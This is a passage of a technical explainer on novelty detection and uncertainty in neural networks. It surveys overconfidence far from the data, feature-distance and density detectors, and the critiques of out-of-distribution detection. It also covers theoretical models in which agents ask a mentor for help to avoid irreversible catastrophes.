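The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It depends only on the differences between the scores. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a difference of 5 gives 0.993 and 10 gives 0.99995.

Now take an input *x*, such as a list of sensor readings, and multiply every number in it by a factor α that keeps growing. The proof has four steps:

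1. The network is piecewise linear. For any given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, every score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constants.
2. The scaled input ends up in one region for good. As α grows, the input moves along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many, the input eventually reaches a region that it never leaves.
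3. The score differences grow without limit. In that last region, the score of class *k* is α(*v<sub>k</sub>*·*x*) + *a<sub>k</sub>*, where *v<sub>k</sub>* holds the region's weights for the class and *a<sub>k</sub>* is its constant. The class with the largest *v<sub>k</sub>*·*x* pulls further ahead of every other class as α grows.
4. Softmax turns the growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

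The curve fitted to the warehouse boxes is the simplest case, with a single region, so its confidence was almost 1 for the 40 kg box.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical weights within a region. If the two highest-scoring classes had identical weights, the difference between their scores would stay fixed as α grew, and the probability would remain split between them. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The phrase "almost any" excludes inputs that produce exact ties, where two classes share the largest *v<sub>k</sub>*·*x*.

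None of these steps depends on which class would be right. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help because it divides all the scores by a constant, and the top score's lead still grows without limit after the division. Chow's rule also fails, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1.

### Confidence on unrelated images

Pixel values have an upper limit, so images can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up random noise before a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Such scaling usually pushes pixel values out of range. When the researchers forced the values back into range,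 the digit network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

Those images are artificial, so pictures from other collections are a fairer test. The CIFAR-10 network chooses between ten classes, so guessing would give a confidence of 0.10. The last column below uses a threshold that 95% of the network's own test pictures pass.

| Pictures given to the CIFAR-10 network | Average confidence | Share that passes the threshold |
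|---|---|---|
| Its own test pictures | 0.949 | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 78% |
| Other kinds of object and animal (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 72% |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 67% |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 82% |

Confidence falls on unrelated pictures, so it gives some information about novelty. But a robot with this threshold would ask for help with one familiar picture in twenty and still act on nearly four in five house numbers. The result also depends on the task. For the digit network, only 12% of pictures of clothing passed the threshold, but 37% of a set of handwritten letters did.

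Hein and colleagues improved these figures by training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence to noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence as much as possible. Average confidence fell to 0.263 on house numbers and to exactly chance, 0.100, on ordinary noise, but stayed at 0.764 on the CIFAR-100 pictures. The extra training evidently helped with some kinds of unfamiliar images but missed the kind that looks most like the familiar classes. It also didn't remove the underlying behaviour, since scaling the input by a median factor of 45 still produced 99.9% confidence.

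Radial-basis networks, an older design, do become uncertain far from their data. They compute each score from the distances to the training examples *x<sub>l</sub>*:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l w_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

The weight *w<sub>kl</sub>* sets how much example *l* counts for or against class *k*, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from every example, all the terms shrink to almost nothing. The scores become equal, and softmax gives each of the *K* classes a probability of 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/*K* once the distance *r* to the nearest example satisfies

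$$r^2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where *A* is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and *A* = 100, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest example is 2.7 units away.

A robot with such a network would ask for help in unfamiliar states. But the network's confidence is also low near a boundary where labels conflict, so low confidence alone wouldn't show which kind of help the robot needs.

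### What class probabilities leave out

The theorem concerns extreme inputs, but class probabilities lack information about novelty much closer to the data as well. Bayes's rule shows why:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how common the input *x* is overall. Dividing by it makes the class probabilities add up to 1 and removes the information about how common *x* is.

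Suppose a robot sorts cups and bowls, which are equally common. One view appears once in 1,000 pictures of cups and once in 9,000 pictures of bowls, so the probability of "cup" is 0.9. Another view is a million times rarer in both classes, but its probability of "cup" is also 0.9 because the ratio is the same. Class probabilities can reveal a conflict between labels, which changes this ratio, but not novelty, because calculating them divides out the view's overall frequency. Softmax has the same property, since adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

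For an input that could never occur in the training data, the formula divides zero by zero. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, conclude that ambiguity between classes has no meaning for such an input. A network still outputs probabilities for it, but these are extrapolations, and networks trained on the same data can produce different ones.

To measure ambiguity, Mukhoti and colleagues use softmax entropy, the entropy of the class probabilities:

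$$H=-\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,\log_2 P(k\mid x)$$

The entropy of a network's prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and 3.3 bits when ten classes share it equally. Unlike confidence, entropy takes all the classes into account. On an unfamiliar input, one trained network may give a high entropy and another a low one.

They prove a version of this for an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities the designer averages. The entropy of the averaged probabilities equals the average entropy of the individual networks plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose an unfamiliar input and a familiar one both have a total entropy of 0.9 bits, with 0.6 bits of disagreement about the first and 0.1 about the second. The individual networks then average 0.3 bits on the unfamiliar input and 0.8 on the familiar one. At least one network must be more certain about the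 unfamiliar input than about the familiar one, and a designer who trains a single network may get that one.

Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore help detect novelty, but the designer has to train and run several networks, whereas measuring distance to the training data takes only one.

### Distances between features

Chernova and Veloso could measure distance directly between states because each state consisted of only a few numbers. Straight-line distance between images is a poor guide to how unfamiliar an image is. For example, a robot above a floor of black and white squares might have a camera that takes images of 100 by 100 pixels. If the robot moves by exactly one square, every pixel switches between 0 and 1, and the distance between the images is √10,000, or 100. If a small object appears instead and reverses the 100 pixels it covers, the distance is only 10, so this measure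 rates the familiar floor as ten times as novel as the object.

A trained network's features are a better space for measuring distance than raw pixels. Features are the numbers that the second-to-last layer outputs and the final layer uses to compute the scores. Training shapes them to separate the classes, so two photographs of cats can have similar features even if few of their pixels match.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, built a novelty detector on this idea. Their program computes a feature vector for every training image once and scales each vector to length 1. It does the same for a new image, then measures the distance from that image's vector to the *k*-th nearest training vector. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, *k* was 50, so one odd training image couldn't make a novel input look familiar.

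The threshold is set so that about 95% of familiar images pass. Changing one example hardly moves it, whereas a single isolated demonstration can inflate a threshold set at three times the average spacing. But this choice also fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, so a robot that makes one decision a second would stop about three times a minute in familiar surroundings.

Sun and colleagues compared the method with softmax confidence on five collections of unrelated pictures. On average, softmax confidence failed to flag 58% of the novel pictures, and neighbour distance failed to flag 29%. Training that also pulled pictures of the same class together in feature space cut the neighbour-distance figure to 11%. These were good results for 2022, but the novel pictures, such as house numbers and textures, looked little like the cats and trucks in the training data. When the novel pictures came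 from CIFAR-100, even the improved version failed to flag 39%.

Feature distance can fail altogether because training rewards a network only for separating the known classes. The features may lose details that don't help with that, so a novel input can end up with nearly the same features as familiar ones, a problem called *feature collapse*. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to classify with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats.

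A feature-distance detector scored an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No distance rule can separate two inputs that have the same features, and a game agent whose features omit the relevant object has the same problem.

### Density for novelty, entropy for ambiguity

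To limit feature collapse, a designer can tie distances between features to distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\ \le\ d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\ \le\ K_U\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. One way to encourage both is to combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving *x* + *g*(*x*), and spectral normalisation limits how much a layer's weights can stretch distances. If *g* stretches distances by at most a factor *c* below 1, the distance between two inputs after the layer is at least 1 − *c* times the distance before it.

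Mukhoti and colleagues built such a network, but for their digit experiment they used cross-validation to set the limit on the weights at 3, which is too loose for that guarantee. The case for their network therefore depends on how well it performs. Even with a strict bound, a small object on the checked floor could move the features only slightly, because *d*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) is a distance between raw inputs.

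An earlier method, DUQ, combined a similar constraint with a radial-basis output that scores an input by its distance to each class centre. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses the distance to the closest centre as DUQ's only uncertainty measure. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that this measure does not separate the two kinds of doubt. If two class centres are 4 units apart, an ambiguous input halfway between them is 2 units from each. A novel input 2 units from the nearest centre in some other direction gets the same score.

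Their own method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, keeps softmax and adds a second measure. After training, it goes through the training images once and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. For a new input, it adds up the densities of these Gaussians at the input's features. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar, and the program disregards the class probabilities. If the density is high, a high softmax entropy marks the input as ambiguous and a low one marks it as clear. These two tests correspond to Chernova and Veloso's, with feature density in place of distance and entropy in place of confidence.

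To test this, Mukhoti and colleagues needed inputs that were ambiguous but familiar. They made 60,000 training images of ambiguous digits by blending the internal codes that an image-generating network assigned to two real digits, such as a 4 and a 9. Each image received several conflicting labels, drawn at random from the probabilities that a group of existing classifiers gave it. They mixed these images with an equal number of ordinary digits and trained three networks on the combined set. They used pictures of clothing as the novel inputs. The table gives each network's AUROC for telling clothing from digits.

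| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early design | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16, larger but without residual connections | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18, with residual connections and spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy did about equally well in all three networks, but its values for clothing overlapped heavily with those for ambiguous digits. Feature density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, but only in the network designed to resist collapse. Feature density couldn't separate ambiguous digits from clear ones because their densities overlapped, though entropy could.

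A second experiment is closer to asking a person for help. A network started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly chose five more images for labelling, up to a total of 300. The images came from a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When the network chose images by softmax entropy, it kept choosing ambiguous ones, and its accuracy never rose above about 50%. When it chose by feature density, it reached 70% after 240 labels. The gap was smaller when the pool held only ordinary digits. The density version then needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and the entropy version needed 245. A robot that asks for help whenever its confidence is low can likewise use up most of its questions on states where its training data conflict.

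The digits are an easy case, though, because the ambiguity was artificial and clothing looks nothing like a digit. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that methods for separating the two uncertainties can model simulated data accurately, but that the estimates often remain entangled on real data. Mukhoti and colleagues' results were much weaker on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their novel pictures were ones that other researchers had selected for fooling classifiers. With a standard network, feature density scored an AUROC of 0.594, while softmax entropy scored 0.507, barely better than chance.

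Fitting one Gaussian per class also repeats the problem with the ring-shaped data set, where the Gaussian gives the empty middle the highest density. Sun and colleagues preferred neighbour distance partly because they found that real features failed a statistical test for Gaussian shape.

### Do the detectors measure the right thing?

The dogs were part of Li and colleagues' wider case against *out-of-distribution detection*, the usual name for judging whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. They argue that better scoring rules can't fix the existing detectors because those detectors measure something else. Confidence and entropy indicate whether the network is unsure which known label fits, and feature distance indicates whether the input's features are unusual, but an input can come from a different source without either being true.

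Some of their evidence shows the same confusion between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs on a larger scale. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Measures such as confidence and entropy barely separated these familiar but ambiguous pictures from pictures of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. When the threshold for such measures was set so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, an average of more than 60% of novel pictures also passed across 14 networks. This is strong evidence against using confidence to detect novelty, but confidence could still be used to detect ambiguity alongside a separate test for novelty.

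Their evidence against feature distance matters more for the two-test design. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and novel pictures, although a real detector never has the novel ones in advance. Even the oracle made errors on difficult collections, which shows that the features lacked some of the information needed to tell the two apart. These errors fell only slowly as networks got larger. The largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5% because of this missing information.

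The ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle because they also used features irrelevant to the novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of one standard distance measure rose by more than ten points on average. But the most useful directions for one set of novel pictures made the detector worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance without knowing what the novelty will look like.

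The same objection applies to ensembles and other methods that estimate uncertainty about a model's weights. That uncertainty disappears with unlimited familiar data, even though novel inputs still exist. In Li and colleagues' experiment with three classes, detection of novel inputs got worse as the training set grew.

They also reject detecting novelty simply by modelling how common each input is. In their example, the familiar data are a bell curve centred on 0 and the novel data a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and achieves an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs from left to right and achieves 0.92. The wrong model does better only because the novel data happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, it would score 0.08, while the accurate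 model would still score 0.86. A robot that doesn't know where novelty will come from should therefore prefer the accurate model.

Li and colleagues consider adding an extra class for "anything else" the most natural solution, but it only partly worked in their test. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Help requests would gradually supply more examples for such a class, but this test suggests those examples would mainly help with similar unfamiliar inputs later.

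Combining the existing measures gave no consistent gain in their experiments. One combination added a confidence score to a distance score, so very high confidence could cancel out a large distance. Chernova and Veloso's rule prevents this because a state must pass the confidence and distance tests separately. Their rule would still fail on the dogs, which look familiar by feature distance and which the network can classify as cats with high confidence.

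Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, answers part of the objection by showing that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. One detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, since the network had trained on them, but the test counted them as novel. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911. Faulty tests of this kind don't explain Li and colleagues' results, however. A check for the same fault flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of data sets, and Balachandran attributes that flag to the pair being inherently hard to separate.

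With the fault corrected, Balachandran found the same gap between oracle and detector across 19 settings. The oracle, a classifier trained with labelled novel examples, detected novelty with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. So the features often contain the information, but a detector built from familiar data alone doesn't weight it correctly.

Evidence from 2026 is divided on the value of modelling the inputs themselves. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared detectors on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Only the methods that model the data themselves protected against failures by flagging novel recordings. This supports Li and colleagues' criticism of classifier-based detectors but not their pessimism about modelling the inputs. The two kinds of detector had complementary strengths,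 and combining them protected against both kinds of failure. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), however, agrees that the probability models of the data assign to an input is an unreliable sign of novelty. It proposes converting the input into what should look like Gaussian noise and testing whether it does.

A robot can decide whether to ask for help without knowing whether a state comes from a different source. If a warehouse lamp dims, every camera image statistically comes from a new source, but the grips that worked yesterday still work. Li and colleagues similarly recommend choosing deliberately between detecting a change and coping with it. They found that training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%. The EEG benchmark recommends testing a detector together with performance on the task it is meant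 to protect. For a robot, that means counting the wrong actions that its requests prevent, as well as the novel images it flags.

Recent comparisons do not identify one detector to use in every case. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared one architecture and differed only in their training. A network's accuracy on its ordinary task did not reliably predict how well detectors worked with it. A designer who retrains a policy to make it more accurate therefore has to test the novelty detector again.

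*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) compared estimates of the two uncertainties with their true values. The closest estimates came from two methods that use Gaussian processes, which are models whose predictions depend on similarity to the training examples. One was SNGP, although Mukhoti and colleagues had reported that their own method beat it on several tests of novelty detection. Most methods tracked how much predictions would vary but missed bias, meaning errors consistently in one direction.

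The hardest of these tests is *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), whose novel pictures come from ImageNet's own validation set. For every network, some version of feature distance based on Gaussians was the best detector or within 2.3 points of it. But all 21 detectors let through at least 64.4% of the novel pictures on every network. The network that did best on other collections let through 65% here, compared with an average of 21% on those collections.

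## A mathematical model of asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

On difficult images, even good novelty detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set that problem aside by assuming that a learner measures distances perfectly, and worked out what it could then guarantee. At each of many steps in their model, an agent (a program that acts on its own) observes a state and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

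Every action carries some risk of *catastrophe*, which here means harm that nobody can undo, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. An action's payoff is the probability that no catastrophe occurs at that step. Payoffs multiply over time, so an agent with a payoff of 0.9999 at each of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

The agent never observes the payoffs. As Plaut and colleagues point out, people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent can therefore learn about danger only from the mentor's answers.

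The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through all *T* steps minus the agent's chance:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the state at step *t*, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's action, π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy and μ<sub>t</sub> gives the payoff. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help should approach zero. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrinks, which would allow any number of catastrophes as long as they became rare. Low regret is little use if the mentor is reckless, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications with no reliably safe mentor.

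### Local generalisation

An agent that asks only occasionally has to reuse old answers, so it needs some reason to think that an answer given in one state applies in another. The model assumes *local generalisation*: for any two states *x* and *x′*,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the difference in payoff, in state *x*, between the mentor's answers for *x* and *x′*. The right side is the distance between the two states multiplied by a constant *L*. Using the mentor's answer for a nearby state therefore lowers the payoff only slightly.

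Suppose a driver comes to a ford, where the road runs through a river, and the water is 20 cm deep. A farmer says to drive through. The next day the water is 22 cm deep and the farmer is away. If *L* is 0.001 per centimetre, following yesterday's advice adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk.

The assumption fails where a small change in the state abruptly changes the risk. If the car's air intake is 50 cm above the road, the farmer would say to drive through water 49 cm deep but to turn back at 51 cm. A driver who followed the advice for 49 cm in 51 cm of water would flood the engine.

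Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) discuss a medical case of this kind in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but the assumption might fail if the risk jumped at 3 mm. They reply that a better description of the state would then place the two spots far apart. At the ford, such a description would record whether the water is above the intake. The assumption then holds, but only if whoever designs the distance measure already knows where the danger lies. The agent needs only the distances, not the description behind them or the value of *L*.

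### Why asking rarely can fail

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalisation, the regret of an agent that asks for help at a vanishing share of steps approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof builds a task from many independent sections. Suppose the agent has a million steps and asks 100 times. The state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the task divides that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff dips to 0.99995 in the middle of the section and returns to 1 at both edges. Local generalisation allows this slope when *L* is 1. Because both actions are equally safe at the edges, an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

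The agent's 100 questions cover at most 100 sections. In the other 9,900 it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong action has only a 0.000025 chance of causing catastrophe on average, but the agent takes about 495,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly four in a million.

The proof needs a number of sections that is neither too small nor too large. With 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each and make no more mistakes. With a million, each dip would be so shallow that an agent wrong at every step would still have about a 78% chance of getting through. The proof uses a number in between, roughly the square root of the product of the number of requests and the number of steps.

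The mentor in this task follows a very irregular policy, with thousands of unrelated switches between actions. Few real tasks are like that, and the theorem does not rule out a guarantee when the mentor's policy is simpler.

### Two kinds of help request

Plaut and colleagues assume for their positive result that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of states to which the class can assign every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "use two hands above a certain weight" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule assigns two hands to a lighter box and one hand to a heavier box. In the worst-case task, the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

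The states must also not be too concentrated in any small region. A stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, makes that condition unnecessary.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class. All have equal weight.
2. At each step, with a fixed probability, it makes a random help request. It follows the answer and lowers the weight of the candidates that would have acted differently.
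3. Otherwise it draws one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and takes that candidate's action as its proposal.
4. It looks through its record of earlier answers for the nearest state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
5. If the state is close enough, the agent carries out the proposal.

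The distance test resembles the one in Confidence-Based Autonomy, except that it only counts recorded cases with the same action. Suppose the record holds the ten warehouse boxes, the threshold is 2 kg, and a badly chosen candidate would lift a 5 kg box with two hands. The nearest recorded box differs by 1 kg, but the nearest one lifted with two hands differs by 4 kg, so the agent asks. The 40 kg box also fails the test.

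The random requests limit the number of mistakes, since candidates that disagree with the mentor lose weight. They can expose errors in states that look familiar, a job that fell to the teacher's corrections in the driving study. The distance test limits the cost of each mistake. The agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action in a state within the threshold distance *r*, so by local generalisation a mistake costs at most *L* × *r*. Together these limits give

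$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \text{number of mistakes}\times L\,r$$

Asking at random without the distance test would leave a few mistakes, any of which could be fatal. The distance test would keep each mistake small, but without random requests the small mistakes would add up, as they do in the task with 10,000 sections.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that a simple policy class is not enough without local generalisation. If any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, an agent that rarely asks for help can't avoid a fatal mistake.

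### The cost of dimension

With constants and logarithms left out, the bounds for a state made up of *n* numbers are

$$\text{regret}\approx T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}},\qquad \text{help requests}\approx T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}$$

For any fixed *n*, the regret and the share of steps with a request both approach zero as *T* grows, but much more slowly when *n* is large. The table applies the formulas to a million steps, with *L* = 1.

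| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Help requests | 100,000 | 720,000 |

The difference comes from the number of examples needed to cover the space of states. Points 0.0001 apart cover a line of length 1 with 10,000 examples, but the same spacing in ten dimensions would take about 10<sup>40</sup>. The algorithm therefore uses a much looser threshold in ten dimensions, which makes each mistake worse. To compensate, it has to make fewer mistakes, which requires more random requests.

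The totals in the table include only random requests. The distance test can add about 10,000 requests in one dimension and 520,000 in ten. In ten dimensions, the limits on the two kinds of request add up to more than the million steps available, so the bound does not rule out a request at every step.

Under these formulas, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help is the square root of its regret. An agent with a regret of 0.01 asks on one step in ten, whatever the dimension. But it needs a million steps to reach that regret in one dimension, and 10<sup>42</sup> steps in ten dimensions. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, and even a network's features usually number in the hundreds.

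These are limits for the worst case, and an agent might do better in an ordinary task. In one dimension, the guarantees are encouraging even with the constants included. Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm for this case, which divides the range of states into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each and copies the answer for later states in the same interval. If the agent uses an interval too often, it splits the interval in half and asks again. Suppose the mentor switches actions only once, the range has length 1 and *L* is 1. Starting with intervals of length 1/20,000, the algorithm then guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 over a million steps, with at most 100,000 requests.

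The regret falls as the planned number of steps increases, not as the agent gains experience during a run. An agent built for a longer run uses a stricter threshold from the start.

### Ambiguous states in the model

The algorithm has no confidence test. It doesn't need one because the mentor's policy is fixed and deterministic, so identical states never have conflicting labels. Nearby states can, but local generalisation means that this ambiguity arises only where the choice of action hardly matters. For example, if the mentor lifts a 9 kg box with two hands and a 10 kg box with one, both grips must be almost equally safe for both boxes.

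The model doesn't cover the warehouse robot that can't detect handles, because its teacher may use different grips for two boxes that both register as 10 kg. The distance between the two states is zero, so if the wrong grip would drop the box, no value of *L* satisfies the formula. The algorithm would also soon stop asking about such boxes except at random, because once its record contains a 10 kg box with each grip, either proposed grip passes the distance test.

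The mentor also has to choose from the agent's list of actions, which rules out the hoist. The mentor is always available, and the state doesn't change during a request.

### Irreversible environments

In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, and regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of states. The 2025 extension, by Plaut and colleagues, adds rewards for useful work and lets the agent's actions determine which states come next. Some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

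The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that learns by trial and error can only guess, but one with a mentor needs to ask only once. Regret in this version compares two separate runs from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell loses reward at every later step. If the comparison used the agent's own states, its behaviour in Hell would count as perfect, because no action there is better than any other.

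The extension keeps the design of a learned policy with random requests and a distance test, but the policy can come from any algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well enough. Plaut and colleagues split the shortfall in reward into the part from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the part from choosing worse actions in the states the agent does reach. They prove that the total is at most *T* + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model. The first guarantee carries over because the algorithm never uses the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including functions built from the chances of reaching particular states.

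With constants left out, the limits on the reward shortfall and on the number of help requests both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

For a million steps in one dimension, that is about 32,000 requests and a shortfall of 32,000 out of a possible reward of a million. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000, so the shortfall is more than half the possible reward.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs perfect distances, which they compare to having a perfect novelty detector. Real distances can fall far short of that, as with the network whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. The agent also starts with no demonstrations and has to cover the whole space by asking, so Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set would improve the bounds considerably.

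In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent that has no mentor. It can either follow an existing policy, which works well in familiar states, or do nothing and receive a reward of zero. If it acts on the first step without checking how unfamiliar the state is, its expected loss can be infinite. If every state is very unfamiliar, it has no safe way to learn and can only keep doing nothing. Asking a mentor for help avoids this problem because the agent learns from the answer, whereas if it does nothing, it doesn't find out what would have happened had it acted.

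### Bayesian rules for deciding when to ask

Earlier theoretical work on asking for help mostly relied on Bayesian inference, in which the agent assigns probabilities to many possible worlds and updates them as it gathers evidence. This approach needs no measure of distance, but the possible worlds must include the true one or one close to it, and the updates must be feasible to compute. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help in environments with traps, but only for a finite number of possible environments with finitely many states.

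*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a much larger set of worlds. The agent keeps the most probable ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. To decide whether to ask, it draws one possible world and one possible mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if the estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random amount, or if its own worst case is zero. For example, if the estimate is 0.8, the worst case is 0.3, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability one quarter. Over time, the probability of asking approaches zero, and the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

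Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) used a simpler rule in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their agent imitates a person and keeps several plausible models of how that person acts. The probability that it takes an action is the lowest that any of these models gives that action, and it asks the person with the remaining probability. If one model of the warehouse teacher gives two hands a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the robot uses two hands with probability 0.2, uses one hand with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7. If both models give each grip a probability of one half, the robot picks a grip at random and never asks. The agent may therefore ask when its models disagree, but not when they agree that the person chooses at random. This suits the robot with an obstacle straight ahead and free space on both sides, but not the robot that can't detect handles,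 because its teacher only appears to choose at random.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for a huge loss, such as −1,000. After long experience of good rewards, it considers that loss very unlikely in familiar situations, but it can't rule it out in a new one. With a possible loss of 1,000, a 0.2% chance of losing that much at every step from then on is enough to trigger this handover. The agent also hands over at random, with a probability that falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step one million.

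If the possible loss is large enough, this agent will never cause an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. That applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may never achieve a success beyond the mentors' abilities. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its beliefs cover every computable world.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out when a learned approximation would make the same decisions as the exact agent about handing over to the mentor. The two are sure to agree if the distance between the exact value and the threshold is greater than any planning error plus the prediction error times the width of the reward range. With a possible loss of 1,000, the range is 1,001 wide. The exact value can be at most 2 above the threshold, so a prediction error of 0.2% is enough to remove any guarantee that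 the approximate agent will act when the exact one would. A larger possible loss makes the agent more cautious, but it also requires more accurate predictions.

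## Game agents that fail to notice what has changed

The guarantees for asking a mentor assume that the agent can tell how far a new state is from the ones it knows. This assumption can fail in game-playing agents, because a trained network may encode little or no information about what has changed. A well-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin.

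### A coin that was always on the right

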